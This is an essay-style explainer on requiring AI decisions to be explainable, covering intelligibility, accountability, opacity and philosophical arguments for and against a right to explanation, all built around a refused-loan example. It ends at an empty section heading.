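# Requiring AI Decisions to Be Explainable: How a System Works and Who Answers for It

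## What it means to require that an AI decision be explainable

The explainability requirement says that someone must be able to explain a decision that rests wholly or partly on artificial intelligence (AI). Many official statements of AI ethics contain a version of it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its version in 2019, updated it in 2024, and sets it out in *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes another in its guidance on AI risk, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

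Requiring an AI decision to be explainable combines two demands. The first, intelligibility, is that people must be able to understand how the system works or why it gave a result. The second, accountability, is that an identifiable person or body must justify the system's conduct to others and bear the consequences. Either demand can be met without the other.

### A refused loan

Ana applies for a loan and the lender refuses. The lender buys a score for each applicant from a scoring company, and it lends to people who score 40 or more. The scoring company uses this formula:

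score = income in thousands of euros + 2 × years in current job − debt in thousands of euros, less 4 more points if income is under 35 and debt is over 5

Ana earns 34,000 euros a year, has spent five years in her job and owes 6,000 euros, which gives her 34 + 10 − 6 = 38 points. Because her income is under 35,000 euros and her debt is over 5,000, she loses another 4 points and ends with 34. Real scoring models may have thousands of terms, but anyone can check this one.

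Ana is the affected person, the one the lender's decision is about. The scoring company is the builder, meaning whoever designs, trains or supplies the system. EU law calls this role the "provider". The lender is the owner, a term used loosely here for whoever owns or runs the system and uses its output on people. EU law calls this role the "deployer", or the "controller" where the subject is personal data. The refusal also restricts Ana's autonomy, because it narrows her options in a way she did not choose. Being detained, losing benefits or losing a job restricts a person's autonomy too, usually more severely.

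Suppose Ana now asks for an explanation. The formula fully explains how the system works, but not who is responsible for the way it works. It counts a year in the same job as much as 2,000 euros of income, takes four extra points from people with modest incomes and more than 5,000 euros of debt, and sets the cutoff at 40. Ana can redo the arithmetic without learning whether the scoring company or the lender made these choices, or which one has to defend them to her. The opposite failure is also easy to imagine. The lender could give her the name of a manager who takes full responsibility for refusals but has never seen the formula.

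The word "why" is also ambiguous. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) discusses a case close to Ana's, a rejected credit card application, and argues that an applicant who asks "why?" wants a justification "in terms of reasons" as well as the causes of the result. A justification consists of good reasons for a decision or for using a system, whether or not those reasons describe how the system reached its result. The lender might defend the four-point deduction with figures on how often such borrowers default, even though those figures are not part of the calculation of Ana's score. A lender could also explain exactly how a formula took ten points off for a foreign surname and still be unable to justify the deduction.

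As Müller reads it, the current demand is that the people who use an AI system be able to explain the decisions they based on it. The software does not have to explain itself. In Ana's case, the demand therefore falls on the lender and, through the lender, on the scoring company.

### Where the two questions come from

The pair of questions comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and a group of co-authors. By 2018 a good many organisations had published principles for AI. Floridi chaired AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of AI, and its scientific committee chose to compare the existing lists before recommending anything. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, worked from six documents:

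- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference of January 2017
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI
- the general principles in the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE
- a statement by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission
- five principles for an AI code in a report by a committee of the UK House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society organisations.

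*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) required each document it compared to be less than three years old, concern AI's effect on society as a whole, and come from a reputable body of at least national scope. The six documents yielded 47 principles in total, after the comparison left out five of Asilomar's 23 principles and kept only three of the Partnership's eight tenets.

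Most of this material fitted under the four principles that medical ethicists commonly use: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (people decide for themselves) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). Floridi and colleagues argued that these principles left out a problem about roles. In medicine it is usually clear who is the doctor and who is the patient, but with AI "we" could be either. A small fraction of humanity designs technologies that change the lives of nearly everyone else, and at best only experts can understand how those technologies work. Floridi and colleagues found that all six documents called in some form for people to understand AI decision-making and hold it to account. They combined these calls into a fifth principle, which they named explicability, made up of intelligibility and accountability.

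The fifth principle is supposed to make the other four workable. To tell whether credit scoring does good or harm, someone has to understand what it does to applicants. The argument from autonomy is that a lender that delegates its loan decisions to a score should know how the score would behave in place of a loan officer. Justice requires someone to be held accountable when things go badly wrong, and because that requires an adequate understanding of why they did, accountability depends on intelligibility. The philosopher Scott Robbins disputes that AI ethics needs the extra principle, arguing that it would make the use of AI redundant.

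The agreement among the six documents is weaker than the count of 47 suggests. The 2018 paper gives "accountability" as the European Group on Ethics' word for the fifth principle, while the 2019 paper gives "transparency" for the same document. Neither paper gives a word for the Montreal Declaration. Some of the agreement came from the people who sorted the principles. Floridi and Cowls also concede that all six documents came from either global initiatives or Western liberal democracies.

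The European Commission's expert group largely adopted the framework for its ethics guidelines of April 2019, but Floridi sat on that group, so the adoption is weaker confirmation than it looks. *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2019) reproduces the guidelines' four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

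The OECD, whose principles had reached 42 countries by the time of the 2019 paper, treats information and accountability separately. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* covers information: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge its results. Under a separate principle, those who build and run AI systems are accountable for their proper functioning and should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable. This arrangement is probably safer for someone checking compliance, because under a single heading a lender could supply whichever half was easier and claim to have met the requirement.

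One of the 20 recommendations in the 2018 paper turns the principle into something Ana could ask for. Under it, individuals should be able to obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision ..." when AI systems make socially significant decisions.

Floridi and his co-authors never quite specify how binding the requirement of explicability is, as Cheon (2025) points out in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*. It could be an absolute command, or only a recommendation to prefer systems that people can explain. Cheon proposes a middle position that medical ethicists also take towards their four principles. On this view, explicability is a prima facie duty, which means it holds in any morally significant use of AI unless good reasons, such as a large gain in diagnostic accuracy, outweigh it. This reading seems the most usable, since it puts the burden of argument on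 whoever wants to do without an explanation.

### Trained models and opacity

Ana's formula is short enough for someone to have written it by hand. A builder who uses machine learning instead starts with a general formula that has adjustable numbers, and with records of past borrowers that include whether each one repaid. A training procedure repeatedly changes the numbers, keeping the changes that bring the output closer to what happened. The resulting formula is called a trained model. The builder tests the model on records that weren't used in training and, if the predictions are good enough, uses it on new applicants.

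Perhaps nobody at the scoring company chose the 2 in front of "years in current job". People chose the data, the goal and the general form of the formula, and someone can ask them to defend those choices. But if asked why the number is 2, they may only be able to answer truthfully that 2 fitted the data best.

Size adds a different difficulty, because more inputs can interact in more ways. In Ana's formula one pair of inputs interacts: whether a debt above 5,000 euros carries an extra penalty depends on income. Three inputs make three possible pairs, and a person can look at all of them. A thousand inputs make 499,500 pairs, not counting groups of three or more. Neural networks, the models behind most recent AI, are harder still to explain because they pass the inputs through layers of intermediate values, which need not correspond to anything with a name, such as income or debt.

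A system is opaque when people cannot see or understand how it works. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* traced opacity to three sources, and much of the later literature starts from them. The first is secrecy. The scoring company could publish its formula but prefers not to. The second is lack of training. Ana gets the formula but cannot read it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) compares her to a motorist who inspects the engine without knowing what the parts do. The third is complexity, which prevents even the engineer who built the model from understanding how it works. Burrell described this as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

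Burrell distinguished the sources of opacity because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adapts the same reasoning to the people who govern AI. Publishing how a system works ends the secrecy but doesn't help an applicant who cannot understand what was published, though a debt adviser who can understand it might help her. Neither is enough for a network with millions of adjustable numbers, which an expert can print out in full and still not follow. So when a system is called a "black box", it matters which source of opacity is at work. A bank may tell an applicant only that "the system has decided" when, as Müller notes, it could find out the reasons if it wanted to. He calls this "shallow" opacity, and uses "standard" opacity for cases where the experts do not know the reasons either. His "deep" opacity, which no expert could ever remove,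 concerns what a body of data might one day reveal about people, so it is more relevant to privacy than to a refusal like Ana's.

Whether a system is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that nobody could understand even in principle from those that are opaque only in practice, to users without the necessary skills. Müller quotes a 2009 definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. Intelligibility also depends on the audience. Floridi and Cowls want systems to be intelligible both to experts, such as engineers, and to non-experts, such as patients or customers. A description that satisfies the scoring company's engineers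 may be useless to Ana.

### Transparency, interpretability, explainability, explicability

Specialists disagree about the four terms used in this area. As late as October 2026, Zhong found in *GFGE* that some researchers distinguish interpretability from explainability while others treat them as the same.

Transparency is usually the widest of the four. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* includes two dictionary senses of the word, that one can see clearly through a thing and that a process is open to inspection and free from secrets. A company may meet the second sense but not the first if it publishes a model in full and the public still can't understand it. PANELFIT's *Transparency*, part of an online set of guidelines, quotes the European expert group, which extended the word to cover "the data, the system and the business models". Under that definition, Ana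 could also ask how the scoring company makes its money.

Two respectable sources give "interpretability" and "explainability" opposite meanings. NIST, which is now revising its framework, uses explainability for "how" a system made a decision, and interpretability for "why" it did so and what the result means to the user. The white paper *Transparent AI* (2025) uses interpretability for a system's internal workings and explainability for the reason behind a particular decision. Practitioners seem closer to the white paper, though the evidence comes from 15 people in one branch of AI, too limited a sample to settle the usage. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of the 15 took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any particular output.

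*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) instead treats transparency as the broader concept and the other two as its parts. It defines transparency for people without a technical background, while explainability requires only that experts in the relevant field can understand the reasons. A lender could therefore meet that standard of explainability with reasons Ana doesn't understand.

A contract or policy that requires an "interpretable" system should also state whether the explanation must cover the whole model or one decision, and who must be able to understand it. "Intelligibility" is a more convenient word for the general idea because it covers both how a system works and why it gave a result.

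Explicability differs from the related terms because it includes responsibility. Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, follows Floridi in using it to mean both intelligibility and accountability. Cheon uses it as a heading for explainability, transparency, interpretability and accountability. Someone who reads "explicable" as a synonym for "explainable" will miss that these writers are also asking for accountability.

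### Explanations and what a person can do with them

An interpretable model, such as Ana's formula, is simple enough for a person to follow from input to result. The people who use it still need an explanation. *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability* observes that builders have attractive, partly standardised tools for explaining black-box models but lack comparable tools for making interpretable models explicable.

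Those tools produce after-the-fact (“post hoc”) explanations, which use a separate method to account for an opaque model's result. One common type, feature attribution, gives each input a share of the result, so Ana might learn how much her debt counted against her. A counterfactual explanation tells her what would have had to be different for the lender to approve the loan. Because these explanations come from outside the model, they can be wrong about it. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did.

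Ana may want an explanation for two different purposes. One is recourse, the ability to get a better decision next time by changing something, such as paying off part of her debt. The other is contestability, the ability to show that the past decision was wrong and have the lender reverse it. If the scoring company had mixed up her debts with another customer's, advice on improving her score would not address the error, and she would need a way to prove the mistake.

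## Why an affected person may be owed an explanation

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what someone wants it for. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar defines explaining as giving an audience information that lets it reach a justified understanding, and what counts as justified varies with the audience's goals and abilities. Someone copying a Lego castle needs the steps, while a borrower who wants to know whether a lender treated her fairly needs the lender's rule and some way to judge it.

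A good reason to want an explanation doesn't yet give anyone a duty to supply it. Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, keeps the two questions apart: a case for a right must also show that the benefits justify the burden on whoever has to explain. Ana's lender could agree that explanations would help its applicants and still deny that it owes them any. (Whether European data protection law already contains such a right is a separate, legal dispute.)

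### Two kinds of autonomy

Most arguments for explaining AI decisions appeal to autonomy, but writers use the word for two different powers.

One reason to explain a decision to the person it affects is that an explanation helps them plan their life and defend it against bad decisions. In Taylor's example, a bank refuses someone a mortgage, and an explanation tells the applicant what to change before applying again. Someone whose health insurer turns her down over an existing condition may be unable to change anything, but knowing the reason can help her look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. Taylor allows that some philosophers would call this pursuing one's goals rather than exercising autonomy, but the choice of term makes little difference to the argument.

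The other is people's power to choose which decisions they hand over to machines. In what Floridi and Cowls call a "decide-to-delegate" model, people hand over a decision when there is an overriding reason, such as efficacy, and can always take it back, as a pilot can switch off the automatic pilot.

Ana's lender may have plenty of the second kind of autonomy. It chose to rely on a score, can learn how the score behaves, and can return to loan officers at any time. Ana made none of these choices, so a lender could fully satisfy the decide-to-delegate model and still leave her with nothing she can use.

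Cheon similarly separates the people who make decisions with an algorithm from the people who receive them, but says explicability supports autonomy only for the decision-makers. For the recipients, it provides warranted trust in the decisions. That seems too little, because a regulator's certificate might give Ana good grounds for trusting the score without helping her learn how to get a loan.

### Informed self-advocacy

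The most developed case for a right to explanation is based on the affected person's ability to plan and object. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) illustrates it with IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers and used to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers couldn't find anyone to explain their results. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

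Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit has to protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a tolerable cost, which means a cost that nobody affected could reasonably reject. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People have an interest in informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to put their interests and values to decision-makers, to adjust their behaviour to the rules, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected.
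2. The interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, because some people there make rules for others and no one person knows everything about how the institution works.
3. Opacity threatens the interest. Someone who doesn't know a rule can neither follow it nor notice that an official has misapplied it.
4. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information do.
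5. Decision-makers can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. People therefore have a claim right to explanation, meaning that decision-makers have a duty to provide it and cannot treat it as a favour.

The same argument covers any opaque bureaucracy, even one that uses no computers. Vredenburgh's other main example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without ever telling him the charge. The argument also covers private institutions if they distribute goods that people need to live on fair terms with others. Ana's lender probably qualifies in a society where people need credit to carry out their plans.

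The fourth step is open to doubt, since evidence of wrongdoing might be enough without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency even though nobody had given Behm an explanation.

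Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. A job applicant rejected because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is a doubtful one. Until someone tells her why the score counts, she has little to object to. This is a convincing argument that people need reasons, but Behm's case also suggests that having a lawyer may matter as much as having an explanation. Vredenburgh's final proposal takes account of this.

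### What the lender would have to tell Ana

Vredenburgh works out what an explanation should contain from what people need to do with it. To object to a rule or its application, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation. For example, in 2017 the US communications regulator asked for public comments on repealing its "net neutrality" rules. If it had asked only whether internet providers should treat all data equally, most people could not have given a useful answer. They needed to know the reasons for the change so they could compare them with their own interests.

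To plan ahead, people need a causal explanation, which describes what generally produces the outcome the rule rewards. For Ana, that outcome is repaying a loan. The lender would tell her about the four-point deduction, explain why it thinks the deduction is appropriate, and describe what tends to help borrowers like her repay. It would not have to reconstruct every step the software took to reach her result. Vredenburgh prefers explaining the causes of repayment to explaining the scoring software, partly because this discourages gaming. For example, if a university ranking counts recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, a university can build a gym and rise in the ranking without making its students better off.

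A short, general explanation is easy to produce but may leave out what the person needs. An explanation that fits one person's circumstances is more useful, but to produce one for everyone, decision-makers would have to collect a great deal of personal data and document every detail of their decisions. Vredenburgh would therefore require only a high-level description of the rules, and would give people free help from experts and advocates in using it.

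Robodebt, Australia's automated system for finding welfare overpayments, spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. Averaging puts 1,000 dollars into every fortnight, including those without work, so benefits that the person properly received look like overpayments. Anyone who knows the averaging rule can show what is wrong with such a debt notice, even without knowing how the system handled that particular file.

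In other cases, people need help from a human. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received denials for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing.

Vredenburgh probably underestimates the burden of explaining complex models. The estimate relies on techniques that build a simpler version of an opaque model and check whether the two agree on new inputs, and Vredenburgh accepts that some decision processes will allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate rules. Where the stakes are high and the decision distributes harms or entitlements, the right to an explanation rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. Vredenburgh also treats this right as one of several that are needed together. Someone refused a state benefit needs an explanation to tell whether they should appeal,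 and an appeals process to get the refusal reversed.

### Explanations that the public can demand

Lazar bases the argument for explanation on power. The paper, written in 2022 and published in 2024 under a slightly different title, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. AI lets fewer people exercise more of this power. For example, COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, informs decisions on pre-trial detention in the United States. If the head of the company that owns it told the engineers to use a different definition of fairness, bail decisions could change across dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could do that without going through legislatures or courts.

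In Lazar's view, the permissible use of power requires more than good ends. The powerful must also use it in the right way, which includes following clear public rules, treating like cases alike and answering challenges. Lazar calls this procedural legitimacy. They must also have the right to use their power, which Lazar calls authority and traces to authorisation by the people subject to it. Only an overwhelmingly important aim can excuse a lack of procedural legitimacy or authority.

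The next premise is that legitimacy and authority depend on publicity, meaning that the people who authorise power must be able to find out whether those who hold it meet these standards. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by secret random selection and keeps no record of their names. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, neither the passer-by nor anyone else can tell whether the constable is genuine. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. The example is persuasive about authority, but it is less clear that a fair decision becomes illegitimate because outsiders cannot check it. Lazar argues that it does, because part of being someone's equal is knowing where one stands, so people who cannot tell whether an official treats them as equals do not have an equal relationship with that official.

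Officials who exercise power through software can meet the publicity requirement only by explaining which rules the software applies, what data went into it, whether small changes in the data would alter the result, and who made the design choices. They owe this explanation primarily to the political community, and it has to let a reasonably competent citizen judge the system. Officials need not explain every decision unprompted, as long as they can do so on request, and an account of the whole system will often be enough.

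This argument also applies to the power to delegate. Lazar compares a community that relies on decisions nobody understands to a person who lives by horoscopes. Even if the person's choices happen to turn out well, they are less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they were right.

Lazar's argument gives Ana a weaker claim to an explanation than Vredenburgh's does. Lazar distinguishes three kinds of power: power that officials exercise in the public's name, power that companies exercise on the public's behalf, as online platforms do when they enforce copyright law, and ordinary market power, which the public merely permits. Procedural legitimacy may not apply at all to market power, which seems to be the kind a typical lender has. A person in pre-trial detention has a much stronger claim, because the state is acting in the public's name. Lazar also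 says that if publishing how a system works would help people game it, the public's representatives can receive the explanation in private. That would satisfy the community's claim but tell the affected person nothing.

### A duty that other duties can outweigh

Cheon's prima facie duty to explain applies to states and lenders alike. Besides accuracy, urgency can outweigh this duty, as in emergency response or financial trading. Privacy can too, because an exhaustive explanation might reveal applicants' sensitive details. Fairness can also outweigh it, because simple, readable models sometimes rely on variables that closely track race or gender.

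These reasons vary in strength. Urgency justifies delaying an explanation, but rarely withholding it after the emergency is over. Privacy may justify withholding other people's data from Ana, but hardly her own. Cheon also holds that the legitimacy of any trade-off depends on whether the people the system affects accept or consent to it. A lender that skipped explanations purely to save money would have trouble meeting this demanding condition.

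Cheon's duty differs in practice from Vredenburgh's right because a lender bound by the duty can cite the burden of explaining in each case. Vredenburgh weighs that burden mainly when deciding whether the right exists and what it includes.

### Doubts about what an explanation can supply

Taylor begins with two fairly modest claims. A good explanation suits its context, and we can explain an event, at least in part, by identifying something that made a difference to it. If Ana had owed 4,000 euros instead of 6,000, she would have scored 40 and got the loan. Knowing that her debt made this difference helps her plan.

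To judge whether a rule is fair, the person it affects needs to know why it is used as well as what it is. In Taylor's example, a bank turns down a mortgage application because the applicant lacks a long-term loan history. The bank might use loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth. The second reason would be less fair and could entrench existing inequality. To find out which reason the bank has, the applicant needs what philosophers call a reason explanation, an account of someone's motives for acting.

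Taylor sees two difficulties here. First, it is an open question whether anyone can reliably identify what made the difference in a complex model's decision, and an explanation that exists only in principle doesn't help the people who need to use it. Second, an automated system has no motives, so Taylor suggests that asking one for its reasons is like asking a cloud to explain why it rained.

Counterfactual explanations partly answer the difficulty about complex models. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that these explanations can, under certain conditions, capture what made the difference. They also take little computation and don't require examining the model's inner workings. But Huang and Grote find them an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. Taylor's doubt therefore has less force when Ana wants to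 plan than when she wants to contest the refusal.

The point about clouds applies only to a demand that the software give reasons. Ana's lender has reasons for using the score, and the scoring company has reasons for how it built the score. Taylor replies that companies usually hide these reasons too. But a company can choose to disclose its reasons, so hiding them doesn't make an explanation impossible. Taylor accepts that people could reasonably ask for a company's reasons once it became more open. The objection is stronger where training set the weights, since the company may have no reason for an exact weight except that it fitted the data.

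Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or reinforces racist policing, people can object without knowing how it does so. Taylor compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which is about what women face rather than what misogynists think. This approach seems well suited to harms to groups. It would do little for Ana if the company had confused her debts with another customer's, because one wrongful refusal would barely change the statistics. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy.

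Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo raise a different doubt in *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025). As Huang and Grote summarise it, people need statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret an algorithmic explanation correctly, and nobody can assume that laypeople have both. Grote and Paulo look instead to something like the regulation of medicine, with independent institutions establishing that models are safe.

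This counts against giving people a technical explanation without further help. It has much less force against Vredenburgh's proposal, which includes free experts for this reason, or Lazar's, which lets representatives examine a system for the public. In a later paper, Huang and Grote recommend caseworkers to help people question a model. They also object that proposals to replace individual explanations, including Grote and Paulo's, leave out the individual's agency. But they do not settle how much such help may cost, and a right that depends on caseworkers does little for people if nobody pays for the caseworkers.

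### Objections to the right itself

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider three popular versions of the right: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that public decisions need justifications all reasonable citizens could accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure the good it is meant to secure. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right.

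If Karlan and Kugelberg are correct, the fourth step of Vredenburgh's argument fails even if explanations improve, because something else protects people as well or better. The weak point in their case is the claim that errors only an explanation would reveal are rare. These errors are hard to count because they tend to stay hidden without one. Behm learned of his test result only because a friend told him. A right can also be worth having for uncommon cases if the harm is bad enough, as when a court is about to send an innocent person to prison. Their argument is stronger where audits and a working appeals process would already catch the same mistakes.

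Taylor also objects that the burden would be large, since taking the case for explanations seriously would mean scrutinising banks, governments, police forces and social media companies far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised actuaries or bank managers. Taylor thinks this means the case for the right has to be very strong, not that the right is refuted. Vredenburgh can reply that institutions already bear some of this burden. UK employers, for example, must give particular reasons for a dismissal if asked. But a general duty on everyone who uses automated decisions would go well beyond that. How far would depend on the detail required, since giving high-level rules would take far less work than explaining each decision.

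### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

Both objections compare automated decisions with others that people accept on less information. Karlan and Kugelberg argue that defenders of the right have no good reason to demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and natural science policy. John Zerilli and colleagues made the comparison with human decision-makers in 2019, in an article on whether there is a double standard. People often don't know why they made a decision, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. If Ana would have had to accept a loan officer's vague impression of her, it seems odd to insist on a full explanation of a formula.

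Lazar answers that an institution can explain a decision without examining anyone's private thoughts. A loan officer can state the procedure she followed, the evidence she used, her rationale, and who authorised her to decide. Someone responsible for an automated system can answer the same questions. On this view, human and automated decisions should meet the same standard, which is higher than the one human institutions often meet now. Vredenburgh's argument implies the same, since it applies to Josef K. as much as to Sarah Bax.

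Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a double standard, identifying two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. They see consequences for areas such as automated transport. Vredenburgh also leaves room for stricter requirements on algorithms, because techniques for explaining them make explanations easier to produce. Lazar's point about concentrated power gives a further reason, since a bad rule in a widely used score harms far more loan applicants than one prejudiced loan officer does.

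A related argument compares AI with medicine, where people sensibly prefer a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. The philosopher Alex London argues that opacity is normal in clinical decisions, so a general demand for explanations is misguided. Lazar replies that medicine has safeguards often missing elsewhere: researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get better. Lending lacks most of these safeguards. The lender's interests differ from Ana's, and if it refuses her, it never finds out whether she would have repaid.

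The double-standard objection is therefore a good argument against rules that single out software just because it is software, but it doesn't defeat a right to an explanation that applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Nor does it defeat a stricter rule for systems that affect far more people than any single official could.

### Other grounds for the duty

Some philosophers agree that decision-makers owe people something but doubt that informed self-advocacy is enough to explain why. Behrends, Basl and Grant (2025), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, appeal to duties of consideration, which decision-makers owe to the people they decide about. These duties concern both what a decision-maker knows and what it does, and using automated systems sometimes violates them. An advantage of this approach is that the duty need not depend on what Ana could do with an explanation.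 If nobody at the lender can tell whether the score reflected what matters in her case, the lender may have failed to consider her properly, even if she would never have appealed or applied again. Grote and Paulo's doubts about laypeople have little bearing on such a duty. However, the duty provides a weighty reason against using opaque systems, which is not quite the same as a right to an explanation.

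Samuel Dishaw's *The right to justification* (2025) also looks for a deeper foundation than self-advocacy. According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. Huang and Grote themselves think justification concerns the use of a model across everyone it affects. On Dishaw's view, the lender could defend its formula with excellent figures on defaults and still owe Ana its reasons for refusing her. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) likewise argues that understanding why a decision is correct serves people better than seeing how an algorithm works internally.

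Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on trust. They reject the common view that informed consent is dead in the digital era, because that view assumes consent is a single transaction that ends once the person agrees. This matters when a company reuses data for a purpose nobody had in mind when the person agreed. If Ana agreed years ago to let a shop keep her payment history, and a scoring company now uses it to judge her loan application, she can hardly have given informed consent to that use.

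## Deciding which decisions must be explained

Nobody wants an explanation for everything a computer does, so a duty to explain must be limited to certain decisions. Many statements of AI ethics apply it to decisions made by AI. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that this is a mistake, and that a decision needs explaining because of the harm it could do, regardless of who or what makes it.

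### The decision or the decision-maker

Robbins thinks that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what made it. Robbins's daughter has to explain herself if she hits her brother, but nobody minds if she suddenly starts to dance and can't say why. It would be odd to conclude from the hitting that all children must be explicable. Similarly, a refused loan needs an explanation whether a clerk, a formula or a neural network refused it. A move in the board game Go needs none, even from a program that has just beaten the world champion.

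For Robbins, the purpose of an explanation is to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a result, which requires knowing which considerations counted towards it. A good track record doesn't provide that knowledge. If a nurse asks why a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient, being told that the surgeon is the best in the world doesn't answer the question. A correct result isn't enough either. Software might label a man a dangerous criminal because of his race. Even if he is dangerous, a judge would need to know the basis of the label in order to reject it.

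Robbins thinks the explanation should go mainly to the person who uses the system. An applicant told that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her probably can't judge whether it was high enough to justify a refusal, but a lending specialist can. Robbins accepts that applicants should sometimes get the explanation too, for other reasons such as recourse. Letting the system's user judge decisions is a narrower purpose than Vredenburgh's informed self-advocacy, and a lender whose staff understood every refusal could achieve it without telling Ana anything.

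Robbins argues that a rule covering all AI would push developers back to hand-coded programs for tasks where nobody needs reasons. Banks use machine learning to detect fraudulent card payments, and when the software flags a payment, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the purchase. Another system detects voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest in emergency calls. Robbins reports that it was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster on average. A third identifies moles that may be cancerous from photographs. Doctors are not required to explain what a malignant mole looks like, and they find it difficult to put into words.

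Many published principles already limit the requirement, for example to decisions that "significantly affect" someone. Robbins answers that spelling out this phrase means listing the decisions that need explanations, and the principle is then no longer about AI. That seems right, and it fits Vredenburgh's argument, which covers bureaucracies without computers. AI still matters in practice because a loan officer can usually give some answer when an applicant asks why, whereas a trained model produces no reasons unless somebody has prepared for the question. A lender that replaces its loan officers with a model may have no new duty to explain its decisions, but it can easily lose the ability to meet the duty it already had.

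### Showing that a use is low-risk

Exempting harmless uses requires someone to establish that they are harmless, usually before anyone has used the system much. Robbins concedes that this would be "incredibly difficult" and that no one could claim the exemption without some standard of risk.

Robbins argues that software for detecting cardiac arrest during emergency calls cannot cause harm, because if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. But operators may come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the software detects one, and then they will miss cases they would have caught on their own. Robbins mentions this worry in a footnote, crediting the philosopher Seumas Miller, but it deserves more weight because it makes the risk depend on how operators behave, which nobody can learn by examining the software.

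The mole detector has a similar problem. Robbins says the consequence of its decision is "simply a biopsy", which is true when it labels a mole malignant. When it wrongly labels one benign, a patient may go home with an untreated cancer. The software also performs poorly on people with dark complexions. Robbins replies that this is a failure of accuracy, and that explaining individual results would not fix it. This is a fair reply, because testing the software separately on patients with different skin colours would reveal the fault sooner than explanations would. Still, a use that is low-risk for most patients may be dangerous for others.

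The typical harm from an error can be trivial even when a few people are seriously harmed. Suppose a bank's fraud software checks ten million payments a month and wrongly blocks one in a thousand, or 10,000 payments. For nearly all of these customers, the block is a nuisance that a text message resolves. But if one in a hundred has no other way to pay for a train home or a prescription, the software leaves 100 people a month without one or the other.

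This suggests that, even without a blanket rule, an owner who wants to go without explanations should have to show why. At a minimum, the owner should record what happens after a false alarm and after a miss, who would notice each error and how quickly, and which people it would hurt most. The owner should also review this justification whenever the use changes. If the bank started closing accounts based on its fraud flags, for example, the decision would be different even though the software was the same.

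### A test for how far a decision restricts autonomy

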